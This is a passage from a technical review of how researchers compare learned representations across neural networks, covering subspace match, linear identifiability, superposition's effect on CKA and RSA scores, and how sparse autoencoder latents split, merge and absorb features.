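Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, replied that representations can be isomorphic even when their match is zero. But any two vector spaces with the same number of dimensions are isomorphic. A neuron that detects French and a neuron that detects fur each span a line, so their representations are isomorphic even though the features differ. Johnson's numerical example also fails. It is meant to have two tiny ReLU networks with identical outputs and no match in the hidden layer, but with the weights and inputs he prints, the outputs differ and some hidden neurons match exactly.

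A different example shows that he was right to distrust the measure. Suppose both networks represent a feature *g*, while only A represents *u* and only B represents *w*. All three are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, and each network mixes its two features over two neurons:

$$a_1 = \frac{g+u}{\sqrt{2}}, \quad a_2 = \frac{g-u}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b_1 = \frac{g+w}{\sqrt{2}}, \quad b_2 = \frac{g-w}{\sqrt{2}}$$

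In each network, the sum of the two neurons gives *g* exactly, up to a constant factor. But half of every neuron's variance comes from something the other network lacks, so every neuron lies at a relative distance of 0.71 from the other network's span. At any tolerance below that, the algorithm removes all four neurons and reports a similarity of zero. Rotating the whole layer does no harm to this measure, but it still tests one neuron at a time, so it misses a shared feature when the neurons mix it with unshared ones. A low subspace match therefore shows that the layers differ somewhere, but not which features they share.

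### When two representations must agree up to a linear map

For one kind of model there is a guarantee. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) studied models whose outputs depend on a product of two vectors. GPT-style language models have this form:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x) \cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x) \cdot g(y'))}$$

The vector *f*(*x*) is the network's final representation of the input, and *g*(*y*) is a learned vector for the possible output *y*, such as the next token. Suppose A and B give every output the same probability for every input. Taking logarithms and subtracting the same expression for some reference output $y_0$ removes the sum in the denominator, which leaves

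$$f_A(x) \cdot [g_A(y) - g_A(y_0)] = f_B(x) \cdot [g_B(y) - g_B(y_0)]$$

If $f_A$ has *d* dimensions, choose *d* outputs whose difference vectors in A are linearly independent. Put these vectors into the columns of a matrix $L_A$, and B's vectors for the same outputs into $L_B$. Then $L_A^{\top} f_A(x) = L_B^{\top} f_B(x)$, and so

$$f_A(x) = M f_B(x), \qquad M = (L_A^{\top})^{-1} L_B^{\top}$$

The matrix *M* is the same for all inputs, so if a linear rule can detect French text from A's final representation, another can detect it from B's, however poorly the neurons of A and B match. *M* may also stretch some directions and shrink others, so it need not be a rotation.

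The guarantee covers only the final representation, and it requires identical output probabilities, which separately trained networks never quite have. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen et al., 2025) proves that two models can have dissimilar representations even when their outputs are very close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This is possible because the divergence gives little weight to rare outputs. If A gives some token a probability of one in a million and B gives it one in a billion, the divergence rises by only about 0.000007, but the two sides of the equation for that token can differ by 6.9. The theory therefore makes a linear relation between two good language models plausible, at least near the output, but experiments are needed to find out how closely real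 models follow it.

### Rotation and sparse autoencoders

An SAE's decoder vectors lie in the same space as the activations, so rotating that space rotates them too. Lan and colleagues therefore compared the relations among latents instead of their directions. After pairing latents by activation correlation, they measured the distance between every two decoder vectors in A, did the same for the partners in B, and computed the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. Rotation does not change these distances, and the comparison works even if the two spaces have different numbers of dimensions. They also used a more flexible measure, based on the linear combinations that agree best.

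As a control, Lan and colleagues re-paired the latents at random and repeated the measurement. The original pairs scored high in the middle layers of several pairs of language models, which suggests that matched latents are arranged similarly in both models. The comparison is less informative about latents without a match. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or spaces and pairs with no top tokens in common. Removing the first kind raised the scores considerably.

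A more direct test is to apply one network's SAE to another network. McCann (2026) did this with a tiny transformer trained on a bracket-matching task and with nine Pythia-70m models that differ in their random seed, in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a preprint by a single independent researcher. He measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation. An SAE from one Pythia model scored below zero in most layers when applied to the others.

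McCann then fitted one rotation for each pair of models at each layer, choosing the *R* that brings the activations $A_N$ of the second model closest to the activations $A_0$ of the first:

$$R = \arg\min_{O^{\top}O = I} \lVert A_N O - A_0 \rVert_F$$

With the activations rotated in this way, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance. Transfer without the rotation failed even within a single training run. An SAE transferred between an early and a late checkpoint of one Pythia model scored −0.86, and a rotation raised this to 0.73. In his summary, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann calls the checkpoint comparison the most doubtful part of the work because it covers only one pair of checkpoints at one layer.

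High explained variance is weaker evidence of shared features than it looks. In the bracket-matching model, McCann also gave the SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the SAE still explained 94% to 98% of the noise's variance. The noise contains no features, so a rotation could restore good reconstruction just by aligning the directions in which the activations vary most.

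He reports that the rotations between models are indistinguishable from random ones, but another of his results is hard to reconcile with this. He trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model and compared their decoder vectors without rotating them. In the intermediate layers, the average best cosine similarity was 0.91 to 0.93. If the decoder vectors were randomly rotated along with the features in 512 dimensions, the best cosine similarity among about 4,000 latents would be around 0.16.

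McCann suggests that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated axes, but this does not explain why the decoders should agree when the activations they reconstruct do not. A simpler possibility is that all the SAEs began training from the same random weights. A dictionary with many more vectors than dimensions can reconstruct activations well even if its vectors stay near their starting positions, and the high cosines would then reflect the shared initialisation. Neither the preprint nor the summary specifies whether the SAEs shared one, so the high cosines remain unexplained. This uncertainty does not affect the transfer test, which applies a single SAE to both models.

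McCann's best evidence about individual features comes from running the same SAE on two Pythia models and correlating each latent's activity in one with its activity in the other. Without a rotation, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the layer, and at most 8% of latents exceeded 0.5. After the rotation, the average rose to between 0.25 and 0.44, and 15% to 51% of latents exceeded 0.5. Many features that would have counted as missing from the second model were present along different directions. But even in the best layer, about half of the latents did not exceed 0.5, so the models must differ by more than a rotation, either in their features or in how they store them.

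## Superposition: the same features compressed in different ways

A rotation mixes features without losing information, so linear regression can undo it. Superposition also mixes features, but it packs more of them into a layer than the layer has neurons, so regression can fail even when two networks store the same features.

Suppose A and B each store three features in two neurons. The features have equal variance, at most one is active at a time, and its value is positive as often as negative, so they are uncorrelated. The neurons are

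$$a_1 = x_1 + x_3,\quad a_2 = x_2 + x_3, \qquad b_1 = x_1 + x_3,\quad b_2 = x_2 - x_3$$

In A, $x_1$ changes only the first neuron, $x_2$ only the second, and $x_3$ both by the same amount. B is the same except that $x_3$ moves the second neuron in the opposite direction. Both networks encode which feature is active and how strongly, but the best linear prediction of $b_2$ from A's neurons explains only a third of its variance. An exact prediction has to flip the sign of $a_2$ whenever both of A's neurons are active, which a weighted sum cannot do.

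### What linear methods can recover

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, describe a layer in superposition by the equation

$$y = Az$$

where *z* lists the values of *n* features, *y* lists the activations of *m* neurons, and *m* is smaller than *n*. Each column of the mixing matrix *A* is the direction of one feature. Two networks with the same features have the same *z* but usually different mixing matrices.

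Their calculations assume whitened features, which are uncorrelated and have mean zero and equal variance. Under this assumption, when each of the *n* features is predicted by the best weighted sum of the *m* neurons, the fractions of variance explained add up to at most *m*, so their average is at most *m*/*n*. In the three-feature example, the average is two thirds. For 1,000 features in 100 neurons, it is 10%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32. Combining neurons was enough in the earlier French example, but here even the best weighted sum of all 100 would leave a typical feature below a correlation threshold of 0.5.

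The feature may still be easy to detect. Suppose each of the 1,000 features is active on 0.5% of inputs, always with the value 1, and the feature directions are random. Projecting the activations onto the French direction gives 1 for French text and 0 for other text, plus interference with a standard deviation of about 0.22. The correlation is low because 99.5% of inputs are not French, and on those the projection is only interference. But classifying an input as French whenever the projection exceeds 0.7 would correctly identify about nine in ten French inputs and misclassify about 0.2% of the others.

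The threshold makes this rule non-linear. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as being in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover its values to within a chosen tolerance, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can.

Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, allows full recovery if at most *k* of the *n* features are active at once, with *k* much smaller than *n*, and the mixing matrix roughly preserves the distances between sparse vectors. One can then recover the features by finding the sparsest list of values that would produce the observed activations. Random matrices very probably meet the second condition once the number of neurons, *m*, reaches some constant times *k* ln(*n*/*k*). With five of 1,000 features active, *k* ln(*n*/*k*) is about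 26, so 100 neurons may well be enough, although the constant is not known in general.

### Why identical features can get low similarity scores

Many studies compare whole layers instead of looking for pairs of units. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how similar a network's activations are for every pair of inputs, then correlates this list of similarities with the other network's list. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), in its linear form, starts from a table of inner products, $K = Y^{\top}Y$, where each column of *Y* holds the activations for one input. With the activations centred on their mean, the score is

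$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_a K_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(K_b^2)}}$$

which is 1 when the two tables are proportional. Rotating a layer changes neither score.

Superposition, however, changes the similarities themselves. In the version of RSA that Liu and colleagues analyse, the similarity of inputs *i* and *j* is

$$y_i \cdot y_j = z_i^{\top} A^{\top} A\, z_j = z_i^{\top} G z_j, \qquad G = A^{\top}A$$

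The Gram matrix *G* contains the inner product of every pair of feature directions. If each feature had its own neuron, *G* could be the identity matrix, and the similarity of two inputs would depend only on the features they had in common. When directions overlap, two inputs with no feature in common can look similar. Liu and colleagues prove that, given many inputs, RSA and linear CKA both approach

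$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a G_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}}$$

The feature values *z* no longer appear in the score, so for two networks with the same features, the score depends only on how each network compresses those features.

Liu and colleagues predict the score by assuming that the two mixing matrices are independent and random, with entries of mean zero and variance σ². The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $A_b A_a^{\top}$. This matrix has *m*² entries, each a sum of *n* products of independent numbers, so each squared entry averages *n*σ⁴ and their sum averages *m*²*n*σ⁴. For normally distributed entries, Tr(*G*²) averages *mn*(*m*+*n*+1)σ⁴. The ratio of these averages is *m*/(*m*+*n*+1), or roughly *m*/*n* when *m* is much smaller than *n*. Under the same assumptions, regressing B's neurons on A's explains a fraction *m*/*n* of the variance in B's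 neurons.

| Neurons per network, for the same 1,000 features | Expected RSA or linear CKA | Variance explained by regression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 500 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 100% |

The last row involves no superposition, and regression recovers everything. RSA and CKA still reach only 0.50 because a random matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, so superposition does not explain the whole loss in these two scores. In simulations with 1,000 features, 2 to 64 of them active at a time, the scores closely followed the predictions.

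A pair of networks that shares fewer features can even get a higher score. Suppose networks A and B each store 1,000 features, with 50 active at a time, and A has 450 neurons. If B stores the same 1,000 features in 150 neurons, the formula gives an expected score of 0.20. If B has 450 neurons but shares only 700 of A's features, the expected score is 0.22. Liu and colleagues call this rank inversion and found it in simulations with networks of about these sizes. A low CKA score is therefore poor evidence that two networks represent different things, and ranking pairs by CKA may not match how many features each pair shares.

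### Recovering the features before comparing them

Liu and colleagues then tested whether undoing the compression restores the score. They trained a linear map to compress 1,024 artificial features into fewer neurons, together with an encoder that recovers the features by keeping only the *k* largest outputs. They trained pairs of these systems on identical data from different random starting points. Regression between the two systems' raw activations got worse as compression increased. But the features recovered from one system predicted the other's neurons almost perfectly, until there were too few neurons to recover the features.

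This encoder was trained on the true feature values, which nobody has for a real network, so Liu and colleagues also trained ordinary SAEs on the activations alone. The SAE latents agreed across systems much better than the raw activations did, but less well than the supervised encoder's outputs. Even this test was easier than working with a real network, because they gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct *k*.

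The earlier *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, by Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), applied the idea to one-to-one matching. If a neuron in B mixes three features equally, it correlates at only 1/√3, or 0.58, with a neuron in A that represents one of them alone. The networks may also mix the same number of features but group them differently. If one neuron in A combines features 1 and 2 and another combines 3 and 4, while one neuron in B combines 2 and 3 and another combines 4 and 5, the best partners share one of their two features and correlate at 0.50. Longon and colleagues prove that exact sparse recovery would restore the matching score to 1.

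They tried this on toy networks that compress 64 features, each active 10% of the time, into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They trained two networks of each size from different starting weights, then used the weights to identify the features both had stored. When they compared neurons by their weights on these shared features, almost every neuron's best match in the other network scored below 0.5. They then trained an SAE with 64 latents on each network and compared the latents instead of the neurons.

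The matching score rose sharply with 16 and 32 neurons, coming close to 1 with 32, but fell with 8. A longer, sparser code might raise the score by itself, so as a control, Longon and colleagues compared one network's trained latents with those of an untrained SAE on the other. They also found that the latents tracked the true features better than the neurons did at every size.

In real image networks the benefit was less consistent. Longon and colleagues trained two copies each of ResNet50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Replacing neurons with SAE latents raised the matching score in both layers tested in ViT-B/16 and in the deeper of the two tested in ResNet50, but lowered it in ResNet50's intermediate layer. They suggest that features in that layer may need little disentangling, so the SAE's errors outweigh its benefit. Because the networks' true features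 are unknown, they could not rule out that the SAEs had constructed new representations instead of recovering existing ones.

In the regressions, latents from one network generally predicted the other's neurons better than raw neurons did. But predicting latents from latents usually worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons, with the 32-neuron toy networks as the only exception. Both SAEs introduce errors, and two SAEs may divide up the same activations differently, so sparse recovery can itself cause matches to fail.

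Longon and colleagues also predicted brain activity, measured by functional MRI while people looked at photographs. Here they applied an SAE only to the artificial network, because they had too little brain data to train a reliable SAE on it. In one representative subject, latents improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer, and the other three subjects showed similar patterns.

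Liu and colleagues tested their theory on two real image models, DINO and CLIP. For each of 630 pairs of layers, they trained two SAEs with a shared set of latents, then used the latents from one layer to predict activations in the other. For most pairs, this worked better than linear regression on the raw activations, as their theory implies. But they trained each encoder partly to reconstruct the other layer's activations. A non-linear encoder trained that way could beat linear regression even without superposition, so this result is weaker evidence than the simulations.

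### One neuron in a large network, several in a small one

Two networks of different sizes may compress the same feature to different degrees. In a 2023 probing study by Gurnee and colleagues, which covered models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, some properties of the context and facts about people, such as their occupation, had their own neurons only in large enough models. A researcher who searched a small model for the counterpart of one of these neurons might find no match, even if the small model encoded the same feature across several neurons.

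The clearest example of such a code is the one for "social security", which the models read as two tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that fire on this phrase but mostly not on other phrases containing just one of the words. Each neuron also fires on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly, so no single neuron reliably detects "social security". But the unrelated phrases differ from neuron to neuron, and the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed.

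However, a probe may need several neurons to detect a feature even without superposition. For example, a network might have one neuron for football players and another for hockey players but none for athletes in general, and a probe that combines these neurons would detect athletes. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which neurons fire together. If each neuron represents one sport, only one should fire for a given athlete, whereas in superposition several should. This check does not help if the feature is a conjunction, such as "living female footballer", because the neurons for its parts also fire together. In that case it is debatable whether the network has the combined feature or only its parts.

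### Do networks pack their features independently?

The estimate of *m*/*n* assumes that two networks pack their features in unrelated ways. Liu and colleagues call this a worst case, because networks with similar architectures and training may develop similar mixing matrices. They also say their theory does not cover correlated features, although real features often occur together.

Linear methods are more useful when features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words appear in passages from Wikipedia. When they compressed the lists heavily or penalised large weights, related words ended up with similar directions. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" near "December", so the presence of one word helped the network reconstruct the other. In the extreme case, where the features vary along only *m* independent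 dimensions, the limit of *m*/*n* no longer applies, because *m* neurons and a linear readout can recover all the features, however large *n* is.

Correlations in the data also make separately trained networks pack features in more similar ways. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from different starting weights on artificial data. The angles between feature directions varied widely from run to run when the inputs were independent, but were almost the same when all the inputs followed a common cyclic pattern.

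Stevinson and colleagues found similar agreement in vision transformers trained on four image datasets. They calculated the cosine similarity between the final layer's directions for each pair of classes, then correlated these values across training runs. The correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.99. The cosines are the entries of the Gram matrix of the directions scaled to unit length, so the formula for unrelated packings would greatly understate the similarity here. But these directions correspond to classes the researchers defined, and features inside the network may agree less.

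*Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) found that overlaps between apparently unrelated features in two small language models partly carried over to larger models from other families, more for some kinds of feature than for others.

So a real pair of networks probably scores above *m*/*n*, but nobody has measured by how much for hidden features in general. The formula shows how inaccurate a comparison of raw activations could be, but researchers can't use it to correct a published score.

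### Features that do not fit

Limited capacity can also leave a network without some features. Longon and colleagues think this explains why recovery lowered the matching score for the 8-neuron networks. The two networks had the same architecture and data, yet few features were stored in both. With 64 features, each active 10% of the time, an average of 6.4 are active at once, so *k* ln(*n*/*k*) is about 15. This is only a rough guide, but it suggests that 8 neurons are too few to hold all 64 features in recoverable form. When a network can't hold every feature, its starting weights can influence which ones it leaves out. A failed match for one of those features correctly indicates that the feature is not shared.

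Partial losses are harder to classify. A network's directions for French and Italian may overlap so much that no decoder can recover which one is active. Liu and colleagues would count this as a real difference from a network that separates the two, so the score should stay below 1 even after the best possible recovery.

*Scaling Laws and Superposition* (2024), a short post on the forum LessWrong, argues that superposition cannot be a complete theory of how networks represent features if strict universality also holds, meaning that equally good models trained on the same data must learn identical features. The argument starts from the finding that a transformer's performance depends mainly on its number of parameters and only weakly on its shape. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width, which is the number of neurons per layer.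 A model with twice the width and a quarter of the layers therefore has as many parameters and should perform about equally well, but it has only half as many neurons in total. To store the same features, it would need to pack twice as many into each neuron. Compressed sensing allows tighter packing only for sparser features. Sparsity is a property of the data, which is the same for both models, so by this argument the wider model could not pack the features more tightly.

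The conclusion follows only if the first model is close to its capacity. If it has spare capacity, the second can pack the same features more tightly. The argument also adds up neurons across layers, which assumes that each layer holds a separate share of the features. But in a transformer, the residual stream can carry one feature through many layers, and the wider model has more room for features at any given layer. The post therefore shows only that universality could fail for lack of space.

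How often this happens depends on whether a small network leaves features out or represents them in overlapping directions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* distinguishes weak superposition from strong superposition, in which the network represents every feature and the directions overlap more as the network gets narrower. Four families of open language models fitted the predictions for strong superposition. If their hidden features behave the same way, narrower models will mostly have noisier versions of the same features, and matching tests will miss more of the features they share with other networks.

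## Split, merged and absorbed features in learned dictionaries

Researchers train SAEs to undo superposition, but two SAEs can divide the same activations among their latents in different ways. A search for matching latents can therefore fail even if the networks underneath represent exactly the same features. The reason lies in the training objective, which in a common form is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

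The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on the total activation of the latents, weighted by λ. TopK SAEs replace this penalty by keeping only the *k* largest activations on each input. Both methods favor reconstructing an input with fewer latents, and neither requires each latent to correspond to one feature.

### Splitting

Suppose a French feature is active on 1% of tokens, always with the value 1. The SAE for network A has a single latent for it. The SAE for network B has four, which fire on French news, fiction, recipes and legal texts. Each covers a quarter of the French tokens, and no two fire together. If a signal that is on for a fraction *q* of tokens is only ever on when another signal, with fraction *p*, is also on, their correlation is

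$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}}$$

With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.0025, the correlation is about 0.50. At a threshold of 0.7, A's French latent has no match, although the sum of B's four latents correlates with it at 1.0. If a rare feature splits into *n* equal latents, each correlates with the original at about 1/√*n*, the same as when a rotation spreads a feature over *n* neurons. An uneven split makes a match more likely. If one of B's latents covered 80% of the French tokens, it would correlate with A's latent at 0.89.

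Splitting lowers the loss when the parts of a feature also differ from one another. Suppose the activation for a French recipe is *f* + *cg*, where *f* is the direction for French, *g* is a perpendicular direction for recipes, and both have length 1. A general French latent alone leaves a squared error of *c*². Adding a second latent for *g* removes the error, but the two latents' activations add up to 1 + *c*. A single latent along *f* + *cg* also removes the error, and its activation is only √(1+*c*²). With *c* = 1, the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. The SAE needs a separate latent like this for every type of French text, so splitting occurs mostly in large dictionaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes an extreme case in which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two.

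In an early example of splitting, a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a similar split in an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B, where one latent fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on those starting with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a probe on the best latent for a letter, then added more latents one at a time. They counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03.

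Decoder cosine may give a different answer from correlation. In the recipe example, the cosine between the split latent's decoder vector and *f* is 1/√(1+*c*²), which is 0.89 for *c* = 0.5 and 0.71 for *c* = 1. All four of B's latents could therefore pass a cosine threshold of 0.7 while none passes the same threshold for correlation. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared two SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the two measures mostly agree for close pairs, with a coefficient of determination of 0.87 above a cosine of 0.5. However, researchers comparing different networks usually have to compare activations, and an even split affects that comparison most.

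Since the sum recovers the feature, one could compare groups of latents instead. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that groups of latents captured labelled visual attributes better than single latents did. However, the matching scores of untrained SAEs also rose with dictionary size, so a larger search succeeds partly because it has more candidates.

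### Merging

A latent can also combine several features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination, and describe it with one. If every combination is equally common, the "blue square" latent fires on a ninth of the images and the "blue" latent on a third, so the formula above gives a correlation of exactly 0.50 between them. None of the six latents in the small SAE has a match at 0.7, although adding the larger SAE's three blue latents together gives "blue" exactly.

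To find out whether real latents are combinations of this sort, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to describe each latent. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital "E". GPT-4o-mini, given descriptions of the entries for one latent, picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

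The meta-SAE's entries also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. One GPT-2 dictionary may therefore have an Einstein latent where a smaller one uses several broader latents together. If the Einstein vector were an equal mixture of four perpendicular directions, its cosine with each would be 0.5, again too low for a match. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the decomposition is approximate. The rest may be noise or something specific to Einstein that no combination of broader entries captures.

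Other mergers come from the training data or from too strict a limit on active latents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the training activations, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If the only French in an SAE's training data came from parliamentary debates, one latent would be enough to represent both French and parliament, while an SAE trained on more varied text could separate them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also cites researchers who found that SAEs mixed correlated features when too few latents could be active at once, and who concluded that many commonly used dictionaries are too sparse.

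### Absorption

In absorption, a general latent stops firing on some of its inputs because a narrower latent fires on them instead. This can happen when two features form a hierarchy, meaning the general one is active whenever the narrow one is. For example, every occurrence of the word "short" is also a word that starts with "s".

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a small artificial example with four features and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. They then made a narrow feature, active on 5% of inputs, appear only together with a general feature, active on 25%. After this change, the general feature's latent did not activate when the narrow feature was present, and the narrow latent's decoder vector became the sum of both features' directions.

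They also proved that this lowers the loss. Let *g* and *n* be perpendicular unit vectors for the general and the narrow feature, and let δ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The encoder vectors are *g* − δ*n* and *n*, and the decoder vectors are *g* and *n* + δ*g*. When both features are present, the latents have activations 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,g + (n + \delta g) = g + n$$

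The reconstruction is perfect for any δ, but the total activation is 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest when absorption is complete. The proof lets the narrow latent's decoder vector grow longer, whereas training usually fixes every decoder vector at length 1. With that constraint, the total is 1 − δ + √(1+δ²), which still falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also notes that the proof compares only SAEs of this one form, so it does not establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs features.

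The same vectors show how absorption affects a match. The table compares a dictionary without absorption to one with complete absorption, using the firing rates from the artificial example.

| Latent | Encoder cosine | Decoder cosine | Activation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Narrow | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Both latents just pass a threshold of 0.7 on every measure, so one absorption need not prevent a match, but more absorptions will. If the general latent excludes two narrow features, its encoder cosine drops to 0.58, and if it loses more than about half of its inputs, its correlation falls below 0.7 too. A general latent that loses many words to narrower latents may therefore go unmatched, even though its decoder vector has not changed.

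Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models by asking Gemma-2-2B to name the first letter of a word. One SAE had a latent that seemed to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but on "short" it did not fire, and a latent for the word "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction a linear probe found for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's cosine. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off affected the model's ability to name the letter far more than switching off any other latent, and this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent. The network therefore did represent "starts with S" on this word, but through a latent that nobody would have given that label.

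Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They think their measured rates are too low, because they counted a case only if the general latent did not activate at all and a single other latent dominated. The review is more cautious, because the rates depend on three hand-set thresholds and have no estimate of false positives. Absorption can also be partial. In another artificial example, where the narrow feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when both features were present.

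Splitting, merging and absorption don't account for every failed match. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 SAEs trained on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Only 44 of them had a latent that matched a true feature at a cosine of 0.95. But splitting occurred in only 5 of the 20 runs at one dictionary size, and the merging that theory predicts for nested features never occurred. Most latents in these runs aligned only partly with any true feature.

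### Two dictionaries for one network

Leask and colleagues used eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. In the second smallest, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) had a decoder cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smallest. One of these 657 fired on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smallest dictionary had cosine similarities of around 0.3 with it.

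Some of these latents represent information that GPT-2 has but the smaller SAE leaves out altogether. Leask and colleagues tested this by adding the larger SAE's latents to the smaller SAE one at a time. Latents whose highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, whereas more similar ones tended to make it worse by adding the same information twice.

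The result of such a comparison also depends on which dictionary's latents are being looked for in the other. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) found that, in a transformer trained on molecules, more than 80% of the latents in a smaller dictionary reappeared in a larger one at a cosine similarity above 0.9, at least in early layers. Under one-to-one matching, a search for the larger dictionary's latents in the smaller one would have to fail more often, because the smaller dictionary has fewer latents.

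Even dictionaries of the same size differ. The two Pythia-160M SAEs that shared only 42% of their latents were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

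Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its partner in the other SAE, with an alignment of just 0.10, fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who thought these SAEs came from two different networks might have concluded that only one network had learned about legal citations.

Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason their SAEs learned different features. Letting more latents be active at once makes absorption rarer, but it reduced the overlap between the SAEs, and longer training increased the overlap even though it also increases absorption. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the available test was designed for a different part of the network.

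### Ninety-six SAEs on the same activations

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each individual latent comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. All the runs used the same activations in the same order. For each latent in one SAE, Gerasimov and colleagues counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7:

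$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match for latent } i}{95}$$

The mean was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Another table in the same paper gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size, so the exact shares are uncertain.

The unstable latents matter less to the reconstruction. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still worsened the reconstruction much less. Automatically generated descriptions of unstable latents often mentioned word fragments, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while those of stable latents more often mentioned phrases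 and grammatical constructions.

However, a latent can have a clear description without representing something the network learned. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could also get high scores for their latents' descriptions, though a much smaller share of the latents was stable. Some interpretable latents without a match, perhaps including some of Paulo and Belrose's examples, may therefore be products of the SAE.

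Although the unstable latents rarely reappear individually, they occupy similar regions of the activation space from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable decoder vectors also approximated the unstable vectors of other SAEs well. They conclude that SAEs often learn different axes within a shared subspace, much as two networks may learn different axes for a layer. But the subspace is large. Its effective dimension was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, against about 80% for stable latents, and even a random vector would have more than half of its squared length inside a subspace of that size.

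Gerasimov and colleagues generated synthetic activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty had generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. Two vectors are enough to span a plane, so many different sets of latents could describe those 20 features about equally well. The 80 generic features reappeared in nearly every SAE, while the latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

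A free choice of axes within the plane may not explain all of this. If the latents lay exactly in the plane and could be combined with non-negative activations to reach every point in it, at least half of all directions in the plane would have a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with one of them. A rate of a quarter suggests that many of the latents also had components outside the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues offer the example as one possible mechanism and do not claim that it produces every unstable latent in a real model.

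### SAE type, threshold and training data

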